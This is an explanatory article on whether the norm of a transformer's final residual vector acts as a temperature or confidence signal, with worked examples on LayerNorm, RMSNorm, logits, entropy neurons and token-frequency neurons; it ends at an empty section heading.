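# Residual stream norm as a confidence or temperature signal in transformers

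## From the residual stream to a probability

A transformer language model takes a text as input and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Just before it assigns these probabilities, the model has condensed the text so far into one vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. A vector has a direction and a length, called the norm. Suppose that a model ranks the same token first at two places in a text, with a probability of 87% at one and 57% at the other. The two vectors must differ. They may point in somewhat different directions, or one may simply be longer, in which case the norm would control the model's confidence. To tell which, we need to know how the model turns the vector into probabilities.

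### The residual stream

The model begins by looking up an embedding, a learned vector, for each token of the input. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions, MLP layers (small feed-forward networks) process each position on its own, and the two kinds alternate. No layer replaces the vector it receives. Each one computes an update and adds it to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the running total the residual stream. With e for the embedding, a for the attention updates and m for the MLP updates, the stream after the last of L pairs of layers is

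x = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

This x is the final residual vector, which has d entries. Its norm is ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + … + x_d²), and its direction is x/‖x‖, the same vector rescaled to length 1.

To trace how layers pass information to one another, Elhage and colleagues left out normalization, the steps that bring a vector to a standard size. They noted that one can merge those steps into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling". This scaling is a nuisance for most of their questions, but the question about the norm is entirely about it.

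The placement of normalization determines whether the norm of x can vary freely. The original transformer used a post-norm design, which normalizes the stream after every addition, giving Norm(x + f(x)), where f is the layer. Most recent large models use pre-norm, x + f(Norm(x)), largely because, as *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) explains, it makes very deep networks easier to train. Each layer in a pre-norm model reads a normalized copy of the stream and adds its output to the unnormalized original. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) points out that the stream's norm is therefore bounded in post-norm models but not in pre-norm ones. In a pre-norm model, the norm can differ between tokens and layers, and it usually grows with depth. The model normalizes the stream itself only once, after the last layer, before turning it into scores.

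### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Two methods of normalization are in common use. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed the older one, LayerNorm, to speed up training. It takes the mean and the variance of the entries of a single vector,

μ = (x₁ + … + x_d) / d

σ² = ((x₁ − μ)² + … + (x_d − μ)²) / d

and then computes

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The model learns the gain vector γ and the bias vector β in training and applies them unchanged to every input. Later implementations add a small constant ε, absent from the 2016 formula, to prevent division by zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its usual size as about 0.00001.

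Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean contributed little, and dropped it. Their RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the entries:

RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √(RMS(x)² + ε)

In their experiments the simpler method performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model.

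For example, the vector x = (1, 2, 3, 6) has norm √50, or about 7.07. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of 3 and divides by the standard deviation of 1.87, which gives (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60) before gain and bias. RMSNorm divides by 3.54 and gives (0.28, 0.57, 0.85, 1.70). The results point in different directions, but both have length exactly 2, the square root of the number of entries.

The norm of x enters the calculation through the normalization scale, the number in the denominator. In RMSNorm, this scale is RMS(x) = ‖x‖/√d, which is proportional to the norm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from x before taking the norm and dividing by √d, so in principle a vector could have a large norm and a small scale. In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) checked whether this happens by passing a million tokens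 of Wikipedia text through seven models. They found that, on average, the hidden vectors have no component along the direction that mean subtraction removes. For typical vectors, the scale and the norm therefore rise and fall together under either method, although an average does not rule out exceptions.

Among the models that Gupta and colleagues examined, the older ones (GPT-2 XL, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia) use LayerNorm, and Llama 2 and Llama 3 use RMSNorm. The newer method has since become the norm in the other sense of the word. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) lists Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek beside Llama as RMSNorm families, and the machine-learning writer Raschka adds gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. OLMo, the open model of the research institute AI2, began with a LayerNorm that had no learned parameters. Its successor OLMo 2 went over to RMSNorm as well, according to Lingle, in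 *Parametric or Nonparametric RMSNorm?*

### Logits, softmax and temperature

After the final normalization comes the unembedding, a matrix W_U with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the normalized vector is that token's logit, its raw score. GPT-2 Small goes from 768 entries to 50,257 logits in this step. The softmax function then converts the logits z into positive numbers that sum to one:

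pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … )

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, because the ratio of two probabilities is pᵢ/pⱼ = exp(zᵢ − zⱼ). Adding 10 to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, while doubling every logit doubles the gaps and squares the ratios, which concentrates probability on the tokens with the highest logits. Logit sharpness means how far apart the logits are.

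A temperature T is a positive number that divides all logits z before the softmax, so the probabilities become softmax(z/T). The table shows the effect of two temperatures on five invented logits.

| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 87.1% | 57.0% |
| B | 1 | 4.3% | 12.7% |
| C | 1 | 4.3% | 12.7% |
| D | 0.5 | 2.6% | 9.9% |
| E | 0 | 1.6% | 7.7% |

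So doubling the temperature lowers the top token's probability from 87% to 57% without changing the ranking of the tokens. The standard measure of this change is the distribution's entropy, H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …), which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens share it equally. With natural logarithms, entropy in the example rises from 0.55 to 1.27, where the maximum is 1.61. Unlike the top probability, entropy depends on the whole distribution. If the top token has 57%, entropy is lower when one other token has most of the remaining probability than when a thousand tokens share it.

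Entropy rises with temperature for any set of logits that are not all equal. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, set out the mathematics in terms of the inverse temperature b = 1/T. The derivative of log Z with respect to b, where Z is the sum of the terms exp(b·zᵢ), is the mean logit under the tempered probabilities. The derivative of that mean is the variance of the logits under the same probabilities. Since H = log Z − b × (mean logit), the two mean-logit terms in the derivative of H cancel, leaving −b × (variance). This is negative unless all logits are equal, so entropy falls as b rises and rises with T. The proof covers a single next-token distribution. For whole generated texts, Mattei and Loureiro dispute the common claim that a higher temperature brings more diversity.

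They also prove a converse, that temperature is the only linear rescaling of logits that never changes which token comes first. This narrows the search for a mechanism that controls confidence, because any part of a model that rescales logits linearly without ever changing the top prediction must act as a temperature.

The final normalization has a suggestive form in this light. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, follow a standard practice and fold the learned gain and bias into the unembedding. For an RMSNorm model without a bias, calling the combined matrix W and the normalization scale s, and neglecting ε, the logits become

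z = Wx / s

The scale s divides Wx exactly as T divides z in z/T. (In a LayerNorm model, the bias adds a fixed offset to each logit that s does not divide, so the match is looser.) However, a user can change T without changing the logits, whereas s changes only when x changes, which may also change Wx. In the opening case, temperature could explain the whole difference only if both positions ranked all the tokens in the same order. That will rarely happen with a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so some of the gap between 87% and 57% will come from the direction of x, and how much comes from the norm has to be measured.

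### A temperature that changes at every token

In language models, temperature (T) is usually a setting. A user or developer picks one value, and the software applies it to every output token after the model has finished its computation. In calibration, engineers instead fit T on labelled examples so that the model's probabilities match how often it is right, but they still use one value for all inputs.

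The formula allows T to vary. Mattei and Loureiro cite several methods in which a neural network outputs a temperature for each input. *Soft Spatial Reasoning* (2026) does this at every reasoning step. A small added network receives the model's final hidden state and the entropy of its next-token distribution, and returns a temperature within a fixed band around a base value. An ordinary language model has no such component, and its designers included the final normalization to stabilize training. The model might still have learned to use s as a temperature that it sets for each token, before any user setting applies.

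### Causing confidence and revealing it

To test whether the norm causes sharpness, a researcher has to change the norm, or block its route to the logits, and see whether the probabilities move. Stolfo and colleagues blocked the route. They replaced the activation of single neurons with its average, once with the normalization scale free to respond and once with the scale frozen at its original value, and compared the effects. To predict confidence from the norm, an outside observer needs only a reliable correlation.

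The norm might track confidence closely without affecting the output, if the same earlier computation drives both. It might also affect the output and still be a poor measure of confidence, because it varies for many unrelated reasons. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to measure the uncertainty of language models, helps explain how a signal can be informative without affecting the output. The token probabilities follow from the hidden state by a fixed computation, so the hidden state contains all the information in the probabilities and may contain more. Some of that extra information could be in the norm. Error detectors already use norms this way. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) records the norm of every attention and MLP update as one of the inputs for predicting whether an answer is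 right, which requires no theory of what those norms do.

Liang and colleagues also use "confidence" only for a model's belief that its answer is correct, and "uncertainty" for the spread of its predictive state. Confidence in their sense can be checked only against the truth. The dial in the opening example concerns confidence in a narrower sense, which is how concentrated the next-token distribution is. A model can put most of its probability on a wrong token, so a norm that predicts low entropy need not predict correct answers.

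Researchers have described the role of the final residual vector's norm in three ways. The first view is that the final normalization discards it, because stretching x stretches s by the same factor, so only the direction of x affects the probabilities. The second is that the norm acts as a temperature. The model lengthens x along directions that the unembedding maps close to zero, partly through what Stolfo and colleagues call entropy neurons, and this shrinks all the logits together. The third view treats the norm as an indicator of confidence or, as Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, of how intensively the model is reasoning.

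## The view that the norm is discarded and only direction counts

The first view rests on a cancellation: any factor that stretches x also stretches the normalization scale. The proof takes a few lines.

### Stretching x leaves every logit unchanged

Multiply x by a positive number c, and set the small constant ε to zero for now. Under RMSNorm,

RMS(c·x) = √((c²x₁² + … + c²x_d²) / d) = c · RMS(x)

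c·x / RMS(c·x) = x / RMS(x)

Under LayerNorm, the mean of c·x is c·μ and its standard deviation is c·σ, so c cancels again:

(c·x − c·μ) / (c·σ) = (x − μ) / σ

The gain, the bias and the unembedding therefore receive the same vector as before and give the same logits. c must be positive because a negative c would reverse the vector. Doubling the earlier example (1, 2, 3, 6) raises its norm from 7.07 to 14.14 and its root mean square from 3.54 to 7.07, but RMSNorm still returns (0.28, 0.57, 0.85, 1.70).

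Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) show in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* that the gradient of the loss with respect to x is at right angles to x. This is because the normalized vector is the same for every c, so a small step along x changes neither the logits nor the loss. Training therefore cannot lower the loss merely by lengthening the final residual vector, although they show that it can once the final normalization is removed. So if x is longer where a model is confident, that is not because training rewarded length itself.

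### How small x must be for ε to matter

With ε back in place, the cancellation is no longer exact. RMSNorm divides by √(RMS(x)² + ε), and in a model without a bias this has the same effect as dividing the ideal logits by a temperature of

T = √(1 + ε / RMS(x)²)

A shorter x now gives a flatter distribution, so the norm does matter in principle. With the usual ε of 0.00001 and a width of 4,096, T reaches 1.01 when the root mean square of x falls to about 0.022, which means a norm of about 1.4. T reaches 2 when the norm falls to about 0.12.

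Real hidden vectors are much longer. Of the seven models that Gupta and colleagues measured, Llama 3 8B had the shortest, with a mean norm of 12.1 over all layers. At that length, T is about 1.00014. The vector after the last layer is usually longer than average, which brings T even closer to 1, so we can ignore ε for ordinary models.

Whether LayerNorm fully discards the norm can affect confidence in a model built for the purpose. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) constructed a transformer by hand that decides whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. It was always right, but the number s that carried its answer shrank as the string got longer, and the probability it assigned to the correct answer drifted towards one half. They repaired this with an extra layer that leaves only s and −s in the vector, with zeros everywhere else.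 With ε = 0, LayerNorm then turns a positive s into √(d/2) and a negative s into −√(d/2), however small s was, so the model is as confident on long strings as on short ones. In their tests of the hand-built models, LayerNorm with a positive ε only slowed the loss of confidence, because ε dominates the denominator once s is small enough.

### Adding the same number to every entry

Adding a number k to every entry of x also leaves LayerNorm's output unchanged, because the mean μ rises by k too and x − μ and σ stay the same. This can change the norm a great deal. For example, adding 10 to each entry of (1, 2, 3, 6) gives (11, 12, 13, 16) and raises the norm from 7.07 to 26.3. LayerNorm returns (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60) for both vectors.

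Adding the constant does change RMSNorm's output. RMSNorm divides the new vector by 13.1 and returns (0.84, 0.91, 0.99, 1.22). The largest entry is now about 1.5 times the smallest, whereas before the addition it was six times the smallest. This is consistent with the scaling proof, because adding a constant changes the vector's direction as well as its length.

Gupta and colleagues explain that, geometrically, LayerNorm removes the component of x along the uniform vector (1, 1, …, 1), rescales the remainder to length 1, and multiplies it by √d. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) traces the missing direction through the learned gain. The normalized entries sum to zero, so after the gain multiplies each one by its γᵢ, the result has no component along (1/γ₁, …, 1/γ_d) for any input. A bias can add a component along this direction, but it is the same for every input,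 so the direction still carries no information about the input.

The loss is slight in trained models. In Llama 3 8B, the average angle between hidden vectors and the uniform vector is 90.01 degrees, almost exactly perpendicular. The exception among the seven models is GPT-2 XL, where the angle is 101.5 degrees and the component along the uniform vector is about a fifth of the hidden vector's length. Removing that component shortens the vector by only 2%, because the lengths of perpendicular components add as squares.

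### A ceiling on logit gaps

If the norm is gone, the direction of x has to account for all differences in confidence between one position and another. We can write down how. Let u be the normalized vector before gain and bias, which always has length √d (neglecting ε), and let w_a and w_b be the unembedding rows of two tokens. In a model without a bias, the gap between their logits is

z_a − z_b = (γ ⊙ (w_a − w_b)) · u = √d · ‖γ ⊙ (w_a − w_b)‖ · cos θ

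where θ is the angle between u and γ ⊙ (w_a − w_b). A cosine is never more than 1, so the gap is never more than √d · ‖γ ⊙ (w_a − w_b)‖. A LayerNorm bias adds a fixed amount for each pair of tokens, which again does not depend on x.

Only the cosine in this formula varies between positions and texts. Suppose that a model has a width of 768 and that ‖γ ⊙ (w_a − w_b)‖ is 1 for tokens A and B. The gap between them can then be at most 27.7, which would make A about a trillion times as probable as B. In the previous section's table, the gap was 3 when A had a probability of 87%, and dividing by a temperature of 2 reduced it to 1.5. These gaps correspond to angles of 83.8 and 86.9 degrees, so a turn of about three degrees is enough to halve the gap for this pair, with no change in the norm of x. To reproduce the whole effect of the temperature, the same turn would also have to halve A's gap with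 every other token.

The ceiling can rise during training because the gain and the unembedding can grow. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) proves a related bound: no logit can exceed the overall size of the weight matrix times the length of its input. The paper's method keeps the matrix's size fixed so that logits cannot explode during training. Ordinary training does not fix the matrix's size, and developers often add a penalty on large logits instead. After training, the ceiling for each pair of tokens is fixed.

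*nGPT* (2024) introduced a transformer in which every hidden vector and every embedding has length 1, so each logit is a cosine and lies between −1 and 1. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a logit of 1 for one token and −1 for all the others would give the top token a probability of only 0.015%. The paper notes that this "limits the confidence (temperature)" of the output, and adds a learned multiplier for each token's logit. The multipliers do not vary with the input, so the model still has to distinguish confident predictions from uncertain ones through direction.

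*Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026) later gave a recipe for applying the design to large hybrid models, which combine attention with other kinds of layer. A language model can evidently work without a freely varying norm, but this does not show whether a model that has one uses it.

There is also some evidence that normalization preserves most of what a hidden vector encodes. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* describes an experiment with probes, small models used to recover the grammatical links between words from hidden vectors. At their best layers, the probes recovered 77.6% of the links from raw vectors and 77.4% from normalized ones. The scores differed by more than 1.5 percentage points only in the deepest layers, where the norms grow sharply. But the experiment tested syntax, so it is weak evidence about confidence. More direct evidence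 has to come from directions that make a model's predictions more or less certain.

### An uncertainty direction in a small model

larry-dial, a writer who studies language models outside working hours, found such a direction in a model about the size of GPT-2 Small. The model came from modded-nanogpt, a code base for training models of this kind quickly. It has a width of 768, eleven layers, and no bias in the output layer. Over the first 600 steps of training, as the loss fell from 10.8 to 3.6, one coordinate of the residual stream, number 275, began to behave unlike almost all the others. It was strongly negative at nearly every position. Neurons in the last MLP layer could push it further down when the context was ambiguous, or back up when they recognized a particular fact.

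Since the width is 768, the normalized vector has length √768, or 27.7. If coordinate 275 accounts for all of that length, the model outputs roughly the unigram distribution, which is how often each token occurs in the training text. That is a sensible prediction when the model has no information about the next token. The token for "the" makes up 3.4% of the text, and the full stop and the comma are even more common.

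To see how closely a single vector could match these frequencies, larry-dial kept the trained unembedding fixed and searched for the input vector that fitted best. It reached a loss of 7.73. A perfect match would score 7.66, and equal probabilities for all tokens would score 10.8. About half of the best vector's magnitude went to coordinate 275, with a quarter each to coordinates 360 and 573. The three seem to cover different kinds of ignorance. Coordinate 360 favours capitalized tokens with no space before them, as at the start of a document, and 573 favours tokens that continue a word. (The search did not hold the vector to length 27.7. However, when coordinates 275 and 573 were tried one at a time, each gave its best match to the frequencies at exactly that length.)

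Moving x in this direction changes the order of the tokens, which changing the temperature cannot do. It brings common words to the top, whatever the model would otherwise have predicted. It can also shrink the entries that carry specific evidence, because the squares of the 768 normalized entries must sum to 768. If coordinate 275 accounts for half of that total, those entries are about 71% of the size they would be if coordinate 275 were zero.

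larry-dial traces the effect's location at coordinate 275 to chance in the random initialization of the embeddings. The most extreme entry in the initial embedding of "the" happened to be −3.7, at that coordinate. Because "the" is so common, this one entry pulled the coordinate's average over the training text down to −0.22, making it one of the most lopsided of the 768 coordinates.

At the first training step, only the unembedding could learn. This step lowered the unembedding weight at coordinate 275 for tokens that tend to follow "the" and raised it for the others. Only about 9,000 of some 50,000 tokens had their weight lowered, but they included many of the most frequent ones. From the second step, the MLP neurons learned too. Because the right answer was usually a frequent token, and frequent tokens now had negative weights at 275, the neurons learned to push the coordinate down. After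 that step, 98% of positions had moved further in the negative direction. This increased the training pressure to keep frequent tokens' weights negative there, and the feedback loop continued.

A two-dimensional toy model that learned to predict digits supports part of this account. When both dimensions started with ordinary random values, the learned pattern spread across both. When the first dimension started at 10 for every input, the pattern shared by all inputs settled in that dimension. So a lopsided start can attract a general-purpose pattern, at least in a very small model. A more convincing test would be to move the extreme value of "the" to another coordinate in the larger model and check whether the uncertainty direction followed. larry-dial mentions deliberate seeding only as an idea for the future.

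All of this comes from one exploratory post about one type of model early in its training. The model also had no output bias. A bias could store the token frequencies directly, and larry-dial expects that it would weaken the pressure to reserve a coordinate for them. The measured fit to the unigram distribution looks solid, but the explanation of its origin is a plausible reconstruction.

### Token frequency neurons

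Stolfo and colleagues found a related mechanism with a more controlled method. They used Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, so they could count exactly how often each token occurs. They first checked that the model falls back on these frequencies. The higher the entropy of its output, the closer the output was to the unigram distribution (the token frequencies in the training text), as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

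Next they built a frequency direction v by taking the logarithm of each token's frequency and subtracting the average of these logarithms over the vocabulary. It has one entry per token, positive for common tokens and negative for rare ones. It is a direction in logit space, whereas coordinate 275 is a direction in the residual stream. Adding a positive multiple of v to the logits makes common tokens more likely and rare ones less likely.

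To find neurons that act through v, they again replaced single activations in the last layer with their averages and recorded how much the loss changed. They then repeated the calculation with a correction. If l is the original vector of logits and l′ the vector after the replacement, the corrected logits are

l″ = l′ + ((l · v − l′ · v) / ‖v‖²) v

The added term restores the component along v to its original value and leaves the rest of l′ unchanged. If a neuron affects the loss mainly by moving the logits along v, the correction should remove most of its effect. It removed a large part of the effect for some neurons, which Stolfo and colleagues named token frequency neurons. They found more in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, where movement along v accounted for up to about 60% of the effect. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, so they estimated its token frequencies from a similar public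 collection. In GPT-2 Small, though, the entropy neurons moved the output relative to the unigram distribution considerably more than the token frequency neurons did.

The correction restores the component along v regardless of what changed it. A neuron that changed the normalization scale would shrink or stretch all the logits, including that component, and the correction would also undo the change to that component. A high share therefore shows that a neuron's effect runs along the frequency direction, but it does not entirely rule out a contribution from the norm.

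When neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M (number 417 in layer 23) becomes more active, the output moves closer to the unigram distribution and its entropy rises. Unexpectedly, the neuron's output weights point against v, so it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model, on average, predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants, so suppressing them brings the output closer to the true frequencies.

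For example, suppose there are only two tokens, with true frequencies of 80% and 20%, and a model makes the logit gap between them 1.5 times as large as it should be. The model then gives the common token a probability of 89%. Suppressing that token until its probability returns to 80% both moves the output closer to the unigram distribution and raises its entropy.

The same neuron can also have the opposite effect on confidence. In another experiment, Stolfo and colleagues gave the model sequences of 100 tokens followed by an exact repetition. Neuron 23.417 became more active during the repetition, and removing this increase raised entropy, so the neuron was making the model more confident on this kind of text. This is probably because the model can copy the next token from the first half, and if that token is rare, suppressing common tokens removes the main alternatives. A temperature above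 1 could not do this, since it raises entropy whatever the logits are. A push in a fixed direction can either sharpen or flatten a distribution, depending on which tokens were already ahead.

### Enlarging one part of x

Directions like these make it plausible that much of a model's confidence is unrelated to the norm. The scaling proof alone cannot establish that all of it is, because the proof applies only when every part of x grows by the same factor. Layers add updates to the stream, and an update lengthens x without turning it only if it points exactly along x. In Chiang and Cholak's hand-built model, LayerNorm erased the size of s because the vector contained nothing else. If the vector had also contained a fixed pair of entries, such as 1 and −1, normalization would have preserved the size of s relative to those entries, and therefore the model's uncertainty.

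*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) separates the two quantities involved. The models in that study infer a hidden cause from one or two of its observed effects. Apart from a fixed bias term, the log-odds they assign to the cause are

A = N / σ

where N measures how far the centred vector points towards one answer over the other, and σ is the normalization scale. When a second observation agrees with the first, the resulting change in A splits into one factor for N and one for σ. Stretching the whole vector would multiply N and σ equally and leave A as it was. An update that enlarges only a part of x that the unembedding hardly reads would raise σ and barely touch N, and if the same holds for every pair of tokens, all the logit gaps shrink together.

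## The view that the norm acts as a temperature

Shrinking all the logit gaps by the same factor has the same effect as raising the temperature. The size of the effect can be calculated with Pythagoras' theorem. Several groups have found neurons in trained models that seem to work this way.

### The read part and the ignored part

From here on, let u be the read part of x, which lies in directions that the unembedding turns into logits. Let v be the ignored part, which lies in directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero. Then x = u + v, with u and v at right angles, and

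‖x‖ = √(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)

In an RMSNorm model without a bias, the logits are Wx/s, as before, with s = ‖x‖/√d. Since Wv is close to zero, Wx is close to Wu, so

z = √d · Wu / √(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)

We can also pull the length of u out of Wu:

z = √d · W(u/‖u‖) · ‖u‖ / √(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)

The vector W(u/‖u‖) depends only on the direction of u, and it determines the ranking of the tokens and the relative sizes of the gaps between their logits. The fraction at the end lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies every logit. It equals 1 when x has no ignored part and falls towards 0 as v grows relative to u.

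Suppose that a layer changes v and leaves u as it was. Wu stays the same while the denominator changes from the old norm of x to the new one, so the new logits are the old logits divided by

T = ‖x_new‖ / ‖x_old‖

If v alone makes x 10% longer, the effect is the same as setting the temperature to 1.1. LayerNorm works the same way once we subtract the mean from x, apart from a complication with its bias.

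This is consistent with scale invariance. Doubling v gives the same probabilities as halving u, because the resulting vectors differ only by a factor of 2, which the normalization removes. Growth in v lowers confidence by tilting x away from the directions that the unembedding reads. Only the direction of x affects the probabilities, but as long as u is constant, the norm of x measures exactly how far x has tilted.

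### A longer vector can be more confident or less

Suppose x has a read part of length 100 and no ignored part, and gives three tokens the logits 4, 2 and 0. One layer then adds an ignored part of length 100, and another doubles the read part.

| Step | ‖u‖ | ‖v‖ | ‖x‖ | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 100 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.44 |
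| Add an ignored part | 100 | 100 | 141.4 | 2.83, 1.41, 0 | 0.768, 0.187, 0.045 | 0.66 |
| Double the read part | 200 | 100 | 223.6 | 3.58, 1.79, 0 | 0.837, 0.140, 0.023 | 0.51 |

The norm rose at both steps, by 41% and then by 58%, but confidence fell at the first step and rose at the second, so the norm alone was not enough to predict either change. The temperature formula is correct for the first step, where T is 1.41. For the second, it would give a temperature of 1.58 and predict a flatter distribution, which is wrong because u changed.

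If the read part kept growing in the same direction, the logits would approach 4, 2 and 0 again but never exceed them. The direction of u therefore sets the sharpest possible distribution, and the ignored part can only flatten it. A layer can use v to sharpen the distribution only by removing some of the ignored part already present.

The temperature is also much more sensitive to small changes in the ignored part v when v is already large. Starting from v = 0, an addition of length 10 gives a temperature of only 1.005, and reaching 2 takes an addition of length 173. If v already has length 100, adding 10 along it gives a temperature of 1.05, and subtracting 10 gives 0.95. So a model that kept a large constant component in the ignored directions could raise or lower its confidence with small updates.

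*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes an experimental architecture designed to use the norm as a temperature. The model stores the direction and norm of the residual stream separately. Layers read only the direction, and each one rotates it by a limited amount and can add to the stored norm. At the end, the model computes the cosine between the final direction and each token's normalized row in the embedding table, and uses the stored norm as an inverse temperature on these cosines. For a given direction, a larger norm therefore always gives a sharper distribution, whereas in an ordinary transformer growth in v makes it flatter.

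### What a LayerNorm bias changes

The normalization scale does not divide the fixed offset that a LayerNorm bias adds to each logit. With f for these offsets and g for the part of the logits that comes from x, the logits after v has grown are

z = g/T + f

A true temperature divides all the logits, so very high values make all tokens almost equally likely. Here T divides only g, so as T rises, the probabilities approach softmax(f), and the ranking of tokens can change. Suppose that g gives tokens A, B and C the values 4, 2 and 0, and that f adds 1 to B. At T = 1, A leads B by 4 to 3. At T = 2 they are tied, and at any higher T, B is ahead.

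The effect on real predictions depends on which tokens f favours. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, removed the bias from GPT-2 and from BERT, a model that fills in masked words. They compared each model's average predictions over 5,000 sequences of web text with word frequencies in its training text. In GPT-2 Small, the bias vector's dot products with the token embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.78 with word frequency. Removing the bias made rare words more likely and common words less likely.

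The table gives their results for the four sizes of GPT-2. Divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the average prediction and the word frequencies. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts human-written text, so lower is better.

| Model | Divergence with bias | Divergence without bias | Perplexity with bias | Perplexity without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 19.4 | 65.9 |
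| GPT-2 Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 14.6 | 21.3 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

Kobayashi and colleagues did not examine the normalization scale, but the formula for z links their result to it. In GPT-2 Small, predictions should move towards something like word frequencies as v grows, so v does not act purely as a temperature. This may be one reason why entropy neurons in that model changed the distance to the unigram distribution more than token frequency neurons did. The effect should be much smaller in GPT-2 Large and XL, where the bias contributes little.

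RMSNorm models without a bias avoid it, but they must still represent word frequency. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) locates word frequency in a direction of the unembedding matrix, which a single least-squares regression on the weights and corpus statistics can recover. A model can move x along this direction by a different amount in each context, and Llama 3.1 70B has learned to suppress the word-frequency prior when the context is informative. Because the unembedding uses this direction, its contribution belongs to u, and growth in v shrinks it along with the rest of u.

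### Large neurons with little visible effect

Each MLP neuron has a fixed output vector w and an activation n that depends on the input. The neuron adds n·w to the residual stream x, so a neuron with a long w can change x considerably. Researchers found neurons with long output vectors and little apparent effect on the logits before anyone had linked these neurons to the model's confidence.

*VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) presents a tool that draws GPT-2's computation as a graph. While developing it, Katz and Belinkov noticed that some neurons in GPT-2 Medium were active on almost every prompt. They checked this on 100 factual prompts that the model completed correctly. Each of the last six layers has 4,096 neurons, and in each layer at least one neuron was among the 100 most active more than 85% of the time.

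These neurons had exceptionally long output vectors. To see which tokens they promoted, Katz and Belinkov applied the logit lens to each output vector, decoding it with the final normalization and the unembedding as if it were a complete residual vector. The resulting distributions were closer to uniform than those of other neurons, so adding these vectors to the stream probably did not favour particular tokens by much.

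Katz and Belinkov called them regularization neurons and suggested that they might add a kind of constant bias to the residual stream. They measured the entropy of the decoded output vectors, not the entropy of the model's predictions. They also did not intervene on the neurons, so their work did not show how the neurons affected the output.

### Entropy and anti-entropy neurons

A year later, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found similar neurons by looking for large weights. Their models were trained with weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, so a neuron with large weights should lower the loss enough to offset the penalty. Most of the neurons with the largest weights responded to the token that marks the beginning of a sequence. But neuron 23.945, in the last layer of their GPT-2 Medium model, had the fifteenth-largest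 weights and the most uniform effect on the logits of any neuron in the model.

A neuron in the last layer can affect only the next-token distribution. If it hardly changes the logits directly, it must either work in some other way or be useless despite the resources it uses. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that such a neuron increases the normalization scale, which brings the logits closer together, much as a higher temperature would.

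They tested this by fixing the neuron's activation at a range of values and doing the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher activations of neuron 23.945 greatly increased the normalization scale and raised the entropy of the output, while the rank of the correct next token stayed about the same. The loss fell where the model had been overconfident and rose where it had been underconfident.

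They called 23.945 an entropy neuron and found a counterpart, neuron 22.2882, whose output vector points in nearly the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.886). Raising the activation of 22.2882 reduced both the normalization scale and the entropy, which makes it an anti-entropy neuron. They found a more striking pair in GPT-2 Small.

Neuron 22.2882 can shorten x only if x already points partly in the direction of 23.945. If x had no component along the direction the two neurons share, both would lengthen it and raise entropy. This fits the earlier calculation, in which an existing ignored part allowed adjustments both up and down. The evidence is weaker for 22.2882 than for 23.945, because 22.2882 sits one layer earlier and can also affect the output through the last layer's attention and MLP.

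Gurnee and colleagues cautioned that they had set the activations by hand, so their results show what the entropy neuron can do, but not that the model uses it to express uncertainty on ordinary text. They had also seen cases in which raising the neuron's activation lowered entropy, and concluded that the true mechanism might be more complicated.

This could happen without a new mechanism in at least two ways, although the study tested neither. At some positions v may point against the neuron's output vector, so that a higher activation shortens x, at least initially. The bias can also reverse the usual effect. Suppose f adds 1 to token A's logit and g adds 1 to token B's, so that each token has a probability of 50%. Dividing g by 2 leaves A's logit 0.5 higher than B's, which raises A's probability to 62%. Entropy therefore falls even though the scale has risen.

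### Freezing the scale

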